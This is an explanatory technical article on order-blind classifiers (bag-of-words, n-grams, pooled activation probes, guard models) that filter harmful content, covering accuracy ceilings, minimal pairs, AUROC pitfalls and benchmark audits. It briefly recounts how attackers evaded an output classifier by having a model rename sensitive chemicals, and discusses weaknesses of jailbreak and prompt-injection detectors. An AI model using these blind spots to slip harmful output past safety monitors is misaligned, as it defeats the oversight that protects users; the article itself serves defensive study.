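# Detecting structured harmful content in model outputs with order-blind classifiers

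## What order-blind classifiers are and where they are used

A classifier is a program that sorts items into classes. Developers of language models and image generators use classifiers to separate harmful material from harmless material, both in the data they train on and in what their models produce. An order-blind classifier does this sorting from the parts that a text or picture contains and takes no account of their arrangement. For a text, the parts are usually words. "The dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" describe different events, yet a count of the words comes out the same for both:

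| Sentence | bit | dog | man | the |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the dog bit the man | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| the man bit the dog | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Each row is a vector, a list of numbers with one place for every word in the vocabulary. A real vocabulary has many thousands of words, and almost all of the numbers are zero for any one sentence. A text in this form is called a bag of words. Since the two rows are equal, a rule that uses only the rows must give both sentences the same score. A minimal pair is two items with the same parts in different arrangements, one harmful and the other harmless. The sentences about the dog and the man are a mild stand-in for such a pair.

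*Down the Rabbit Hole* (Govers, Feldman and colleagues, 2021), a survey of research on detecting extremism and hate speech online, reports that literature reviews from before 2015 found that deep neural networks scored 5 to 20% lower on F1 than older classifiers such as naive Bayes and support vector machines, which commonly take word counts as input. F1 combines the share of harmful items a classifier flags with the share of its flags that are correct. Transformers, the kind of network behind today's language models, later outperformed the older classifiers. Order-blind methods are still widely used, mostly because they need little computing power.

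### Building a bag-of-words classifier

The construction takes four steps: count, weight, add up, compare. Counting gives the vector in the table. Weighting deals with words like "the", which turn up in every text and so carry little information about any of them. The standard scheme is TF-IDF, short for term frequency times inverse document frequency. The term frequency tf(w, x) is the number of times that word w occurs in text x. The inverse document frequency is

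idf(w) = log( N / df(w) )

where N is the number of texts in the training collection and df(w) is the number of them that contain w. A word that occurs in all of them gets log 1, which is 0, and drops out.

Training then supplies a weight θ(w) for every word, positive if the word is typical of the class that the filter should catch and negative if it is typical of the rest. The score of a text is the sum over all words

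s(x) = Σ θ(w) · tf(w, x) · idf(w)

and the classifier flags the text if s(x) exceeds a threshold.

Suppose an insurer wants to pick out claims about dog bites from 1,000 claims. "The" occurs in all of them, "man" in 200, "bit" in 100 and "dog" in 50, so their inverse document frequencies (using natural logarithms) are 0, 1.61, 2.30 and 3.00. Suppose training gives "bit" a weight of 1, "dog" a weight of 0.5 and "man" a weight of 0. "The dog bit the man" then scores 1 × 2.30 + 0.5 × 3.00 = 3.80, and a threshold of 3 flags it. "The man bit the dog" also scores 3.80, so it is wrongly flagged as a dog bite. A sum does not depend on the order of its terms, so no other choice of weights or threshold would separate the two sentences.

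### Four grades of order-blindness

Few filters in use are as simple as the insurer's. Filters can be divided into four grades by how much the order of the text can affect the score.

Grade 1 is the strict bag, which discards all order. Its crudest form is a word list. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, used one to keep a language model from learning biology relevant to biological weapons. They applied it to about 410 million web documents before the main phase of training. The list has 6,178 terms, which a language model extracted from scientific papers on the unwanted topics, and any document containing two or more of them goes to a second, slower classifier. About 92% of the documents fell below that threshold and went into the training data after only a string lookup. On labelled test documents, the list caught 98% of the unwanted ones, but only 58% of the documents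 it flagged were unwanted, and only 44% once the test set also contained web pages. The list is strictly a hybrid, because some entries are phrases, such as "memory b cells", that keep their internal order.

For images, the equivalent of a bag of words is a bag of patches, made by cutting the image into small squares and counting how often each kind occurs. Filters built on part detectors can also ignore position. NudeNet, which *Robust and Generalizable Safety Steering for Text-to-Image Diffusion Transformers* (2026) uses to evaluate generated images, draws boxes around body parts and gives each a confidence score. A filter that flags an image whenever any listed part passes the confidence threshold ignores the positions that the boxes record.

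Grade 2 is the bag of n-grams. An n-gram is a run of n consecutive words, and counting runs instead of single words preserves word order only within each run. Runs of two (bigrams) are enough to distinguish the two sentences about the dog and the man, since only one contains "dog bit". But they can't distinguish "the dog bit the man near the gate", in which a dog bites a man, from "the man near the dog bit the gate", in which a man bites a gate, because both sentences contain the same seven bigrams.

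The best-known program of this kind is fastText, from Facebook's AI research group. Joulin, Grave and colleagues described the method in *Bag of Tricks for Efficient Text Classification* (2016). It gives every word a vector of learned numbers, averages the vectors over the text and passes the average to a linear classifier. Averaging ignores word order, as counting words does, so they added n-grams to recover some local order. They reported that bigrams improved accuracy by 1 to 4%. On one set of Amazon reviews, accuracy rose from 55.8% to 60.2%. A pass through the largest training sets took about ten seconds on an ordinary processor, compared with seven hours on a graphics processor for the deepest network they tested against.

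That speed explains why fastText is still a standard tool for filtering training data ten years later. *Ultra-FineWeb* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) uses it with runs of up to three words to select high-quality web text, not to remove harm. The paper estimates that scoring 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) takes 1,000 hours on a machine with 80 CPUs. A classifier built on a language model would need about 6,000 hours of time on an H100, a far more expensive graphics processor. *GneissWeb* (2025) also cites effectiveness and computational efficiency as the reason for using its two fastText filters.

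The case for order-blind classifiers is less clear when the target is harmful content. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) compared several ways of finding text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Matching a list of names took the least compute, and fastText with bigrams still took orders of magnitude less than a small language model. But on synthetic test documents, a large language model with written instructions reached an F1 of 0.96 and a small fine-tuned one reached 0.94, while fastText scored lower than both. Anthropic scanned its corpus with the small language model, and adding the list of names did not consistently improve the results. Filters that need little compute also differ in what they flag as harmful. In *What Are They Filtering Out?* (2025), a classifier called Profanity Check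 flagged only 35.8% of the sentences that fastText had flagged.

Grade 3 is order-blind pooling of features that carry context. Pooling means reducing many features or scores to one, for instance by taking their mean. The main example today is the activation probe, a small classifier whose input is the numbers (activations) that a language model computes internally for each token. The activation for "dog" after "the man bit the" differs from the activation for "dog" at the start of a sentence, so the features already reflect some word order. A mean-pooled probe scores every token and averages the scores. Shuffling the words changes the activations and may change the score, but shuffling the activations after they are computed does not change the score. How much structure such a probe can detect is an empirical question. Probes that depend on token position fall outside this grade, such as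 the variant in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) that scores only the last token.

Probes need little extra compute because the monitored model has already computed the activations. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) describe work at Google DeepMind on detecting requests for help with cyberattacks. They estimate that their probes use less than a ten-thousandth of the compute of language-model classifiers, and their findings informed probes that now run on Gemini, Google's main model. *Prompted to Discriminate* (2026) cites a saving of about six orders of magnitude over a separate language-model monitor. Either saving is large enough for a developer to run a probe on all traffic.

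Grade 4 contains models that could use order but often behave as if they did not, which only a test can establish. The safety checker that comes with the image generator Stable Diffusion is a candidate. *DiffGuard* (2024) describes how the checker converts a finished image into a single vector with CLIP, a network that matches pictures with captions. The checker then compares that vector with 17 fixed vectors for unsafe concepts, and blacks out the image if any similarity passes its threshold. Q16, another image classifier that researchers still use in 2026, also compares a CLIP vector with a fixed set. CLIP has access to the layout of the picture, but nothing in the comparison guarantees that two layouts of the same objects end up far apart. Some text filters have a similar design. For its language models, *Apertus* (2025) scored documents for toxicity with a small network on top of one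 vector per document, and dropped the highest-scoring 5% in each language.

Guard models, language models trained to label prompts or responses as safe or unsafe, can also fall into this grade. They process words in sequence, so their design allows them to use order. In *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?*, Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026) tested whether such models use the written rule they are supposed to apply, which is a different part of their input. In one example, a company kept personal data for 400 days under a rule that requires deletion within 90. A deployed guard correctly flagged the case, but it still did so after the researchers replaced the rule with an unrelated one or deleted it. Latent Policy Guard, which takes a custom rule as input, cited the position of the right clause 91 to 95% of the time, yet barely changed its verdict when they swapped the clause for a permissive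 one. Some of the other guards never receive the rule, so they fail because applying it is outside their scope. The result shows that a model can have access to information without using it, although ignoring a rule is not the same as ignoring word order.

A similar doubt concerns vocabulary. In *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026), a guard flagged 0.4% of harmless requests that contain a violent word, such as "how do I kill a Python process". After extra training on harmful text, it flagged 9%.

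### Output classifiers and their errors

An output classifier scores a model's response rather than the user's query. Guard models can score either. *ProGuard* (2025) formally defines a guard as judging the query and, optionally, the response against a fixed list of kinds of harm. Because guards work on text, a developer can move one from model to model, whereas an activation probe is specific to the model version that supplied its activations. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) describes this trade-off.

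A classifier that sees only the response can miss harmful content. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) found in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that attackers had got past Anthropic's earlier output classifier by asking the model to replace the names of sensitive chemicals with innocent ones, so that the response looked harmless without the request. To address this, they built a classifier that scores the response together with the conversation before it. People paid to attack the systems found 13 serious vulnerabilities in the old one over 695,000 queries and 2 in the new one over 226,000, about half the rate.

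A classifier's false positive rate is the share of harmless items it flags, and its false negative rate is the share of harmful items it misses. For a mean-pooled linear probe, Kramár and colleagues measured a false positive rate of 1.05% on short everyday prompts and a false negative rate of 13.69% on short attack prompts. At these rates, if one prompt in 1,000 is an attack, a million prompts would produce about 10,500 false alarms and 863 correct ones. For this reason, developers often use a classifier that needs little compute as the first stage of a cascade. It checks everything and passes doubtful cases to a classifier that needs more, instead of refusing them. The final system of Cunningham and colleagues uses a linear probe as its first stage. The system flags 0.05% of production traffic, while its predecessor refused 0.38%.

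Both rates depend on the threshold, but AUROC does not. It is the probability that a random harmful item scores above a random harmless one, counting a tie as half, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking. A model with a high AUROC can still classify poorly if its threshold is badly set. On a benchmark of cases from twenty areas of regulation, Sadhu and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.908 for the guard model Qwen3Guard, so it ranked about 91 in 100 such pairs correctly. Its F1 was only 0.158 at the default threshold, and resetting the threshold with ten labelled pairs raised that to 0.804.

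An average AUROC can also mislead by hiding how differently two classifiers perform on individual sources. Sadhu and colleagues tested their own activation probe on eleven sources, each time leaving the tested source out of the calibration data. The probe and a TF-IDF bag of words both had a mean AUROC of 0.728. On the regulatory cases, the probe scored 0.783 and the bag of words 0.523, which is close to guessing. On a set of legal questions, the probe scored 0.549 and the bag of words 0.865.

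### Arrangement and combination

Whether order-blindness matters depends on the type of harm. Some text becomes harmful or harmless when its parts are reordered. For example, "Turn off the power, then open the case" is sound advice for repairing a computer, but the same words reordered as "Open the case, then turn off the power" could give someone a shock.

Other harm comes from combining parts that are harmless alone, in any order. For example, a dinner plan is hazardous if it includes both peanut sauce and a guest with a peanut allergy, whichever it mentions first. An order-blind classifier can catch this. If the sauce and the allergy each add 1 to the score and the threshold is 1.5, the classifier flags only plans that contain both. The word list of O'Brien and colleagues uses the same principle by requiring two terms.

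Adding up separate weights does not cover every combination, though. Sadhu and colleagues built a benchmark that crosses two rules with two scenarios so that neither the rule nor the scenario alone predicts the answer, and none of the fast detectors they tested could handle it. For example, suppose one rule requires data to be deleted within 90 days, another requires it to be stored for at least a year, and each is applied to data kept for 30 days and for 400. Keeping data for 400 days violates the first rule, and keeping it for only 30 violates the second. If each rule and each scenario adds a fixed amount to the score, the two violations have the same combined score as the two permitted cases, so no threshold can separate the violations from the permitted cases. An order-blind classifier can still get all four cases right if it has a separate weight for each pairing of rule and scenario.

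## What can be detected when order is thrown away

An order-blind classifier gives every rearrangement of a text the same score. This puts a ceiling on its accuracy, which a developer can calculate from labelled examples before training anything. Sort the examples into groups so that all members of a group have the same bag of words. The classifier must then either flag a whole group or pass a whole group. If a share p of the group is harmful, flagging it is right for a share p of the members, and passing it is right for the remaining 1 − p. No order-blind rule, however large or well trained, is right on more than max(p, 1 − p) of the group. Over the whole collection, the ceiling is

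best accuracy = Σ w(b) · max( p(b), 1 − p(b) )

where the sum runs over all bags b, w(b) is the share of the examples that have bag b, and p(b) is the harmful share among those.

### A worked example

Suppose a test set contains 500 harmful and 500 harmless outputs, and 100 of the harmful ones each form a minimal pair with a harmless output that has the same words in a different order. The other 800 outputs have bags of words that occur in only one class, so an order-blind classifier can label all of them correctly. It must give both members of a minimal pair the same score, so it labels only one of them correctly. Its best possible accuracy is therefore 900 out of 1,000, or 90%.

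With a high threshold, the classifier flags only the 400 unpaired harmful outputs. Recall, the share of harmful outputs flagged, is then 80%, with no false positives. With a lower threshold, the classifier also flags the remaining 100 harmful outputs and their harmless twins, which make up 20% of the harmless outputs. Between these two thresholds, each additional harmful output the classifier catches adds one false positive.

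The AUROC looks much better. There are 500 × 500 = 250,000 ways to match a harmful output with a harmless one, and the classifier ranks them all correctly except for the 100 × 100 = 10,000 matches among the paired outputs. In those matches, the harmful outputs have the same set of scores as the harmless ones, so half of the matches count as correct. The AUROC is therefore 245,000 / 250,000 = 0.98. On the paired outputs alone it is 0.5, the value for guessing, so a high AUROC can hide complete failure on harm that depends on arrangement.

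The effect gets stronger as such harm gets rarer. If a share s of each class consists of twins, the best possible accuracy is 1 − s/2, but the best possible AUROC is 1 − s²/2. When s is small, s² is much smaller, so the twins barely lower the AUROC.

| Share of each class in minimal pairs | Best accuracy | Recall without false positives | Best AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 97.5% | 95% | 0.999 |
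| 20% | 90% | 80% | 0.98 |
| 50% | 75% | 50% | 0.875 |
| 100% | 50% | 0% | 0.5 |

Real traffic is rarely half harmful, which also makes accuracy misleading. If 50 outputs share a bag and one of them is harmful, passing them all is 98% accurate but misses the harmful one. A developer who considers a miss c times as bad as a false alarm should flag a group whenever its harmful fraction p exceeds 1/(1 + c). With c = 99, the threshold is 1%, so the filter would flag all 50 outputs, raising 49 false alarms to catch one harmful output.

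The ceiling from this formula is informative for short outputs and for test sets that deliberately include reordered copies of the same text. Two documents of several hundred words almost never have the same bag of words by accident, so on an ordinary benchmark of long texts each group has one member and the calculated ceiling is 100%. A classifier could be sure of reaching that figure only by memorising the answers.

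### What n-grams add

The same argument applies to any set of features. Replacing single words with n-grams splits some of the groups, because texts with the same words can contain different runs of words, and splitting a group can raise the ceiling but never lower it. Some groups survive the change, however. Take these two sentences:

- Then open the valve then light the burner then leave
- Then light the burner then open the valve then leave

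Both contain the same nine bigrams. These record that "open" follows a "then" and "valve" precedes one, but the three occurrences of "then" are interchangeable, so the counts don't show which step is first. Because "the" also repeats, the same nine bigrams fit two more sentences, in which someone opens the burner and lights the valve, in either order. Trigrams distinguish all four sentences. The first sentence above contains "valve then light" and "burner then leave", the second contains "burner then open" and "valve then leave", and their other six trigrams are the same.

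The run length n needed to detect the order of steps depends on the words between them. Suppose every step has the same k-word connector before and after it. A run that shows which step comes first must include the last word of one step, the whole connector and the first word of the next step, so n must be at least k + 2. Any shorter run contains words from at most one step and the connectors around it, so exchanging two steps leaves all the shorter runs unchanged. If the connector is "then", runs of three words are enough. If it is "and then", a classifier needs runs of four, so a fastText filter with runs of up to three words, like the one in *Ultra-FineWeb*, could not detect the exchange.

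Words that the steps share effectively lengthen the connector between them. In "check the valve then open the valve then close the valve then leave", the repeated part is "the valve then", so only runs of five or more words show whether opening or closing comes first. Numbered steps are easier because "1. open" and "1. light" are different bigrams.

The rule agrees with a theorem about DNA sequencing, in which machines read a long strand as many short, overlapping pieces. *Reconstruction of Strings from their Substrings Spectrum* (Marcovich and Yaakobi, 2019) cites Ukkonen's proof that if no run of L − 1 characters occurs twice in a string, the counts of its runs of length L determine the whole string. With words in place of characters, a text that never repeats a run of n − 1 words is the only text with its n-gram counts. A repeated connector of k words breaks this condition until n − 1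 exceeds k, so the smallest n that works is again k + 2. A text that does repeat a run of n − 1 words can still be the only one with its counts. "Then open valves then leave" repeats "then", but no other sentence has the same four bigrams.

Gallé and Tealdi studied how much of a document someone could rebuild from its n-gram counts by representing the problem as a graph. Each n-gram becomes an arrow from its first n − 1 words to its last n − 1 words. Every route that uses each arrow exactly once spells out a text with the same counts, and the valve sentence has four such routes. A developer who uses bigrams can quickly check whether any other text has the same counts as a given one. Filtser, Jin and colleagues (2013), in *Efficient determination of the unique decodability of a string*, describe an algorithm that does this for two-character pieces in time proportional to the length of the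 string plus the size of the alphabet, and words can be treated as characters.

A classifier may not be able to use a set of n-grams, even if the set determines the order of the text. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 100 million bigrams and a trillion trigrams, most of which never occur in any training set. For example, a filter's learned weight for "valve then light" does not apply to "valve then ignite".

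### Order-blindness and additivity

An order-blind classifier that is also additive is limited in how it uses the information it receives. An additive classifier scores each feature separately and adds the scores, as the insurer's dog-bite filter did. FastText is additive too, because applying a linear function to the average of the word vectors gives the same result as applying it to each vector and averaging the results. Each word therefore contributes a fixed amount, divided by the length of the text.

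A sum of separate scores can represent "A and B together", as with the peanut sauce and the allergic guest. It cannot represent the crossed pattern in the benchmark of Sadhu and colleagues, and four inequalities prove it. Let r₁ be the score of the 90-day deletion rule and r₂ the score of the one-year storage rule. Let d₃₀ and d₄₀₀ be the scores for data kept for 30 and for 400 days, and let t be the threshold. The two violations must score above it:

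r₁ + d₄₀₀ > t

r₂ + d₃₀ > t

The two permitted cases must not:

r₁ + d₃₀ ≤ t

r₂ + d₄₀₀ ≤ t

Adding the first two inequalities gives r₁ + r₂ + d₃₀ + d₄₀₀ > 2t, but adding the last two shows that the same sum is at most 2t. No choice of scores can satisfy all four, so an additive classifier can get at most three of the four cases right, for reasons unrelated to word order.

Taking the highest of the separate scores is even weaker than summing them. Some filters do this, for instance by flagging an image if any detected body part's score exceeds a threshold. If A and B are each harmless alone, neither score may exceed the threshold. The higher of the two then doesn't exceed it either, so the filter allows A and B together, even if the combination is harmful. A maximum of separate scores can represent "A or B" and little else. If a filter takes the mean instead, harmless text around a harmful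 part dilutes its score.

Both limits disappear if the classifier applies a non-linear function after adding up. Zaheer, Kottur and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Sets*, proved that a function of a set ignores the order of the elements if and only if it has the form

f(X) = ρ( Σ φ(x) )

where φ turns each element x into a number or a vector, the sum runs over the elements of the set X, and ρ is a function of the total. The theorem holds for elements from a countable collection, such as the words of a language. For elements that can take any real value, such as the activations inside a language model, they could prove it only for sets of a fixed size.

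One direction of the theorem holds because a sum is the same in any order, so ρ's output is too. The other direction is that summing loses only the order, provided that φ is well chosen. For example, suppose φ maps "dog" to 1, "man" to 10, "bit" to 100 and "the" to 1,000. "The dog bit the man" then adds up to 2,111, and the digits show that "the" occurs twice and each of the other words once. The example therefore works for bags, where words can repeat, as well as for sets. From the total, ρ can work out any combination of words, including the crossed pattern. "The man bit the dog" also adds up to 2,111, so no ρ can tell the two sentences apart.

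In practice, φ and ρ are neural networks that learn from examples. A developer could instead keep an additive classifier and give it a weight for every pair of words, but a vocabulary of 10,000 words would need about 50 million such weights. When order is irrelevant, ignoring it can be an advantage. Zaheer and colleagues trained networks to add up to 10 digits and tested them on up to 100. The order-blind network did much better on the longer lists than recurrent networks, which process the digits in sequence.

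A maximum also becomes more powerful when each element is represented by a vector and the network takes the maximum of each coordinate separately. *How Powerful are Graph Neural Networks?* (2018) proves that, with suitable features, the result shows exactly which elements are present but not how often each occurs. Such a network could recognise when A and B are both present, but it could not distinguish one "take a tablet" from the same line repeated ten times.

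| Method | A or B | A and B | Crossed pattern | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum of separate scores | yes | no | no | no |
| Sum of separate scores | yes | yes | no | no |
| Non-linear function of a sum (Deep Sets) | yes | yes | yes | no |

A filter that misses a harmful combination may need only a non-linear function on top of the same order-blind features. If it fails on minimal pairs that differ only in order, it needs features that capture order.

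### How often the words alone settle the order

The main reply to this argument is that minimal pairs are rare in natural text. Most bags of words have only one plausible order, and a powerful enough ρ could infer it. The p(b) in the ceiling would then be close to 0 or 1 for almost every bag that occurs in practice.

Whitammer, Lanka and colleagues (2021), in *Studying word order through iterative shuffling*, tested this idea by rebuilding sentences from their words. Their program starts with the words in random order and has no access to the original order. In each round, it cuts the sequence in three to five places, rearranges the pieces and uses GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, to score how probable each new version is. It keeps the most probable version if that improves on the current one, and stops after 128 rounds without improvement.

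For each of several length ranges, the experiment used 1,000 unpunctuated sentences from each of three sources: Yelp reviews, Wikipedia and abstracts of scientific papers. It compared the rebuilt sentences with the originals using BLEU, which measures how many short runs of words two texts share and is 100 for identical texts. Scores were between 75 and 82 for sentences of 5 to 9 words, between 37 and 52 for 20 to 29 words, and between 23 and 31 for 40 to 49 words.

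BLEU penalises harmless rearrangements, so three people also rated 250 of the Wikipedia pairs for similarity of meaning. The program had restored 47 of these sentences exactly. More than half of the pairs with sentences of fewer than 20 words had the same or a similar meaning, but the proportion dropped sharply for longer sentences. Context helped a great deal. When GPT-2 had the preceding text in order and only the last seven tokens were unordered, it gave the true order the highest probability of the 5,040 possible orders 83% of the time.

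The researchers then tested how much worse classifiers do when the original word order is lost. They trained BERT, another early transformer, on normally ordered text, then gave it sentences with their words in the original order, in random order and in the order the program had inferred.

| Task | Original order | Random order | Rebuilt order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does one sentence follow from another? (MNLI) | 83.7% | 65.5% | 79.4% |
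| Does a sentence answer a question? (QNLI) | 90.7% | 74.8% | 86.4% |
| Do two questions mean the same? (QQP) | 87.3% | 72.3% | 84.4% |
| Is a film review positive? (SST-2) | 91.9% | 80.7% | 86.0% |

Rebuilding the order recovered about three quarters or more of the loss on the first three tasks, but slightly less than half of it on film reviews. Random order lowered scores most on the task of judging whether a sentence is grammatical, where the correlation with the correct answers fell from 0.58 to almost zero, and rebuilding raised it to 0.39. Since the program and BERT together receive only a bag of words, they form an order-blind classifier, with two language models serving as ρ. The results are strong evidence that a low score from a simple bag-of-words classifier does not prove that a task needs order.

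### When the reply fails

A model can't reliably infer word order from the words alone when two people or things could swap roles. Chen, O'Donnell and Reddy (2024), in *When does word order matter and when doesn't it?*, trained a model to unscramble sentences from Wikipedia and tested it on 1,000 artificial sentences of each of two types. It restored 94.8% of sentences like "Sam throws the rock", where only Sam can do the throwing, but 50.6% of sentences like "Sam beats John", which is about what guessing the order of the two names would give.

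Only a minority of sentences need word order to show who does what. In *Experimentally measuring the redundancy of grammatical cues in transitive clauses*, Mahowald, Diachek and colleagues (2022) took verbs with their subjects and objects from real text, removed the order and the grammatical endings, and asked people which noun was doing the action. English speakers were right about 89% of the time and Russian speakers about 87%. A neural network that did a similar task in 30 languages had a median accuracy of 87%. The researchers concluded that speakers need grammatical cues such as word order to show who does what in at most 10 to 15% of natural sentences. They left out clauses with pronouns, whose form often shows their role ("he" or "him"). Including these clauses raises the estimated accuracy for English to about 95%.

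These averages are a poor guide to harmful text, though. People did worse when both nouns referred to living beings, as they do in a sentence about who threatened whom, and worst when a lifeless subject acted on a living object. On about 5% of the English items, most people chose the wrong noun because the words suggested a more typical event than the one in the text. The experiment also covered only a verb and two nouns, while a long sentence contains many more relations to work out.

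Fully shuffled sentences are harder to restore when they are long. In *Language Re-generation*, Mohammadi, Frank and colleagues (2026) trained small GPT-2 models to unscramble such sentences. The models restored 23% exactly when the sentences averaged about 12 words, but only 1% when they averaged about 47. In the output for the long sentences, related words were about as close together as in ordinary English, but few of the original grammatical relations survived. When the researchers shuffled words only within windows of three, longer sentences were easier than short ones, with exact matches rising from 17% to 25%. Long sentences are therefore much easier to rebuild when every word stays near its original position. The base models had seen only scrambled text before this training, so models pretrained on ordinary English could well do better.

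A language model may fail to put scrambled parts back in order even when only one order is possible. *How Order-Sensitive Are LLMs?* (Kang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models on 3,543 fixed four-character expressions in Chinese, Japanese and Korean, which avoid the ambiguity of whole sentences. The models were given every wrong order of each expression and, without examples or written reasoning, restored between 12 and 31%. Written reasoning raised the best result to 62%, and the models date from 2025 or earlier, so these figures are better evidence that inferring order takes computation than that models have a permanent limit.

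The effect of a failed reconstruction depends on the task. In a second experiment, Chen and colleagues measured how much information the scrambled words carry about the original sentence and compared this with how often RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, gave the same answer after scrambling. When judging film reviews, RoBERTa almost always gave the same answer, however hard the sentence was to unscramble. When deciding whether one statement follows from another, its consistency fell to near chance if the words carried little information about their order. Across all seven tasks, the estimated effect was large but imprecise, and its interval just included zero.

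Instructions are hard to reconstruct because swapping quantities between ingredients can leave the text plausible. In an example from Whitammer and colleagues, a recipe calls for 12 ounces of beer and 4 cups of cheese, and their program rebuilt it with 4 ounces of beer and 12 cups of cheese. The program also turned "winner owes loser 50 dollars" into "loser owes winner 50 dollars", and a mouse that chases a cat into a cat that chases a mouse. In each case, it produced the order that GPT-2 rated as more probable. A filter that works this way will miss the harmful member of a minimal pair whenever the harmless one is the more usual wording.

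## Checking whether a dataset needs order

The ceiling formula is little help with long texts, because almost every one has a bag of words to itself. A developer then has to find out by experiment whether the labels in a dataset depend on word order. The audit has five steps:

1. Train a bag-of-words model on the labelled examples. Its score is the lexical floor.
2. Shuffle the words of the test examples and score them again with a model that can use order.
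3. Test the classifier on data from sources that were absent from its training.
4. Replace the harmful content of the test examples with harmless content, but keep the phrasing.
5. Build examples in which no single factor predicts the label.

Steps 1 and 2 measure how much the labels depend on order. Steps 3 to 5 show whether a high-scoring classifier has learned to recognise harm or only the wording that accompanies it in one dataset.

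### Finding the lexical floor

The lexical floor is the score of the best bag-of-words model on a benchmark. Developers usually measure it using TF-IDF with logistic regression, which fits one weight to each feature. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) uses up to 20,000 single words and bigrams to measure how well wording alone identifies prompt injection, which is text that tries to override a language model's instructions. Since bigrams preserve some word order, a developer should also train a model on single words only. The gap between the two scores shows how much very local order adds.

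The model must not be scored on its own training examples. Cross-validation avoids this by dividing the data into, say, five parts, training the model on four, scoring it on the fifth, and repeating until every part has been used for scoring. Examples that share text have to stay in the same part, or the model can score well just by recognising them.

The training set also has to be large enough, because a baseline trained on too few examples makes every other classifier look better than it is. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026), a TF-IDF model for toxic text had an AUROC of 0.904 with about 5,000 labelled examples but only 0.836 with 500. With full training sets, TF-IDF reached 0.90 to 0.98 on toxic text and on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's safety training. On classifying text as positive or negative, it reached 0.83, compared with 0.97 for a method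 that used a language model's activations. The paper attributes this gap to sarcasm and to negation, as in "not bad". The TF-IDF model included bigrams and could have learned "not bad", so negation over longer distances is a more likely cause.

Sadhu and colleagues measured the floors of fourteen public benchmarks, seven for compliance with written rules and seven for safety. They called a benchmark degenerate if its floor was high and their own activation probe did not significantly exceed it. Four of the compliance benchmarks and two of the safety benchmarks were degenerate. The scores for compliance, as AUROC, were:

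| Benchmark | Lexical floor | Probe | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| DynaBench | 0.982 | 0.784 | degenerate |
| AIReg-Bench | 0.957 | 0.943 | degenerate |
| SafePyramid | over 0.90 | 0.871 | degenerate |
| OmniCompliance | 0.896 | 0.952 | degenerate |
| CompliBench | 0.879 | 0.700 | borderline |
| FlexBench | 0.802 | 0.832 | clean |
| IFEval | 0.574 | 0.628 | clean |

On OmniCompliance, the probe's average was above the floor, but the probe clearly beat the strongest simple baseline in only 11 of 20 areas of regulation, one short of the threshold the researchers had set in advance. In 14 of the 20 areas, the strongest baseline was a measure of positive and negative tone fitted to film reviews.

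Sadhu and colleagues trace the high floors to how people build benchmarks. If the label exists before someone writes the text, or if the writer already knows the outcome of the case, the vocabulary tends to reveal the label. OmniCompliance cases have a field that states the outcome, such as a fine for privacy violations. Deleting this field lowered the probe's mean AUROC only from 0.968 to 0.952, because the rest of the text contained the same information. Expert labels don't solve the problem either, since a bag of words still reached 0.957 on the expert-labelled AIReg-Bench from the style of the documents.

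The floor also depends on the bag-of-words model's training data. The 0.982 figure for DynaBench comes from cross-validation within the test set. Trained on the benchmark's own training set, the same model scored close to chance on the test set. The revealing vocabulary was therefore specific to the test set, and a developer who calculated only one of the two floors would have missed this.

A developer can read the weights of a bag-of-words model to see which words it relies on. In *PIDS-Bench* (2026), a detector of prompt injection gave high weights to words such as "disregard", "instructions" and "hidden". Of 872 difficult but harmless prompts from outside sources, 198 (22.7%) contained words about overriding instructions, and 342 (39.2%) contained words about systems, tools or context. *An Empirical Study of Multi-Generation Sampling for Jailbreak Detection* (2026) inspected a TF-IDF detector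 for model outputs in the same way. The detector gave its highest weights to wording typical of instructions, so it raised a false alarm on an output in that style. The outputs of successful jailbreaks did not consistently contain such wording, so relying on it also leads to misses.

### Shuffling the test examples

If a task needs word order, shuffling the words should reduce a classifier's accuracy to the level of guessing. Pham, Bui and colleagues (2020), in *Out of Order*, turned this idea into a word-order sensitivity score:

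s = (100 − p) / (100 − b)

Here p is the percentage of correct answers after shuffling, and b is the percentage that guessing would achieve. The formula assumes an accuracy of 100% before shuffling, so the test includes only examples that the classifier originally got right. A score of 0 means that shuffling did not lower accuracy, and a score of 1 means that accuracy fell to the level of guessing.

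For example, one task is to decide whether a statement follows from a passage (RTE). With two equally common answers, b is 50. Accuracy after shuffling was 75.69%, so

s = (100 − 75.69) / (100 − 50) = 24.31 / 50 = 0.49

Shuffling therefore removed about half of the classifier's advantage over guessing.

Pham and colleagues applied the test to six yes-or-no tasks from GLUE, a standard collection of language tests. They used BERT and two related models, RoBERTa and ALBERT, and averaged the results over the three models and ten random shuffles. In each example they shuffled one sentence and left any other text intact. They also tried milder changes, such as cutting the sentence into runs of three words and shuffling the runs, or swapping two nouns. The table shows the percentage of correct answers that stayed correct after each change, and s is calculated from the single-word shuffles.

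| Task | Words shuffled | Runs of three shuffled | Two nouns swapped | s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the sentence grammatical? (CoLA) | 50.7 | 56.4 | 71.8 | 0.99 |
| Does a statement follow from a passage? (RTE) | 75.7 | 85.2 | 85.9 | 0.49 |
| Do two questions mean the same? (QQP) | 83.2 | 89.0 | 86.9 | 0.34 |
| Do two sentences mean the same? (MRPC) | 83.9 | 89.4 | 96.5 | 0.32 |
| Is a film review positive? (SST-2) | 84.0 | 90.6 | 97.8 | 0.32 |
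| Does a text answer a question? (QNLI) | 89.4 | 95.3 | 94.3 | 0.21 |

On five of the six tasks, roughly 75 to 90% of the correct answers stayed the same when the words were completely shuffled. Accuracy fell to chance only on the task of judging grammar. Swapping nouns is the closest of these changes to a minimal pair, and it also left most answers unchanged. RoBERTa correctly judged that a passage answered a question about how long Phillips managed the Apollo missions. It gave the same answer, with 0.99 confidence, when the question was how long Apollo managed the Phillips missions.

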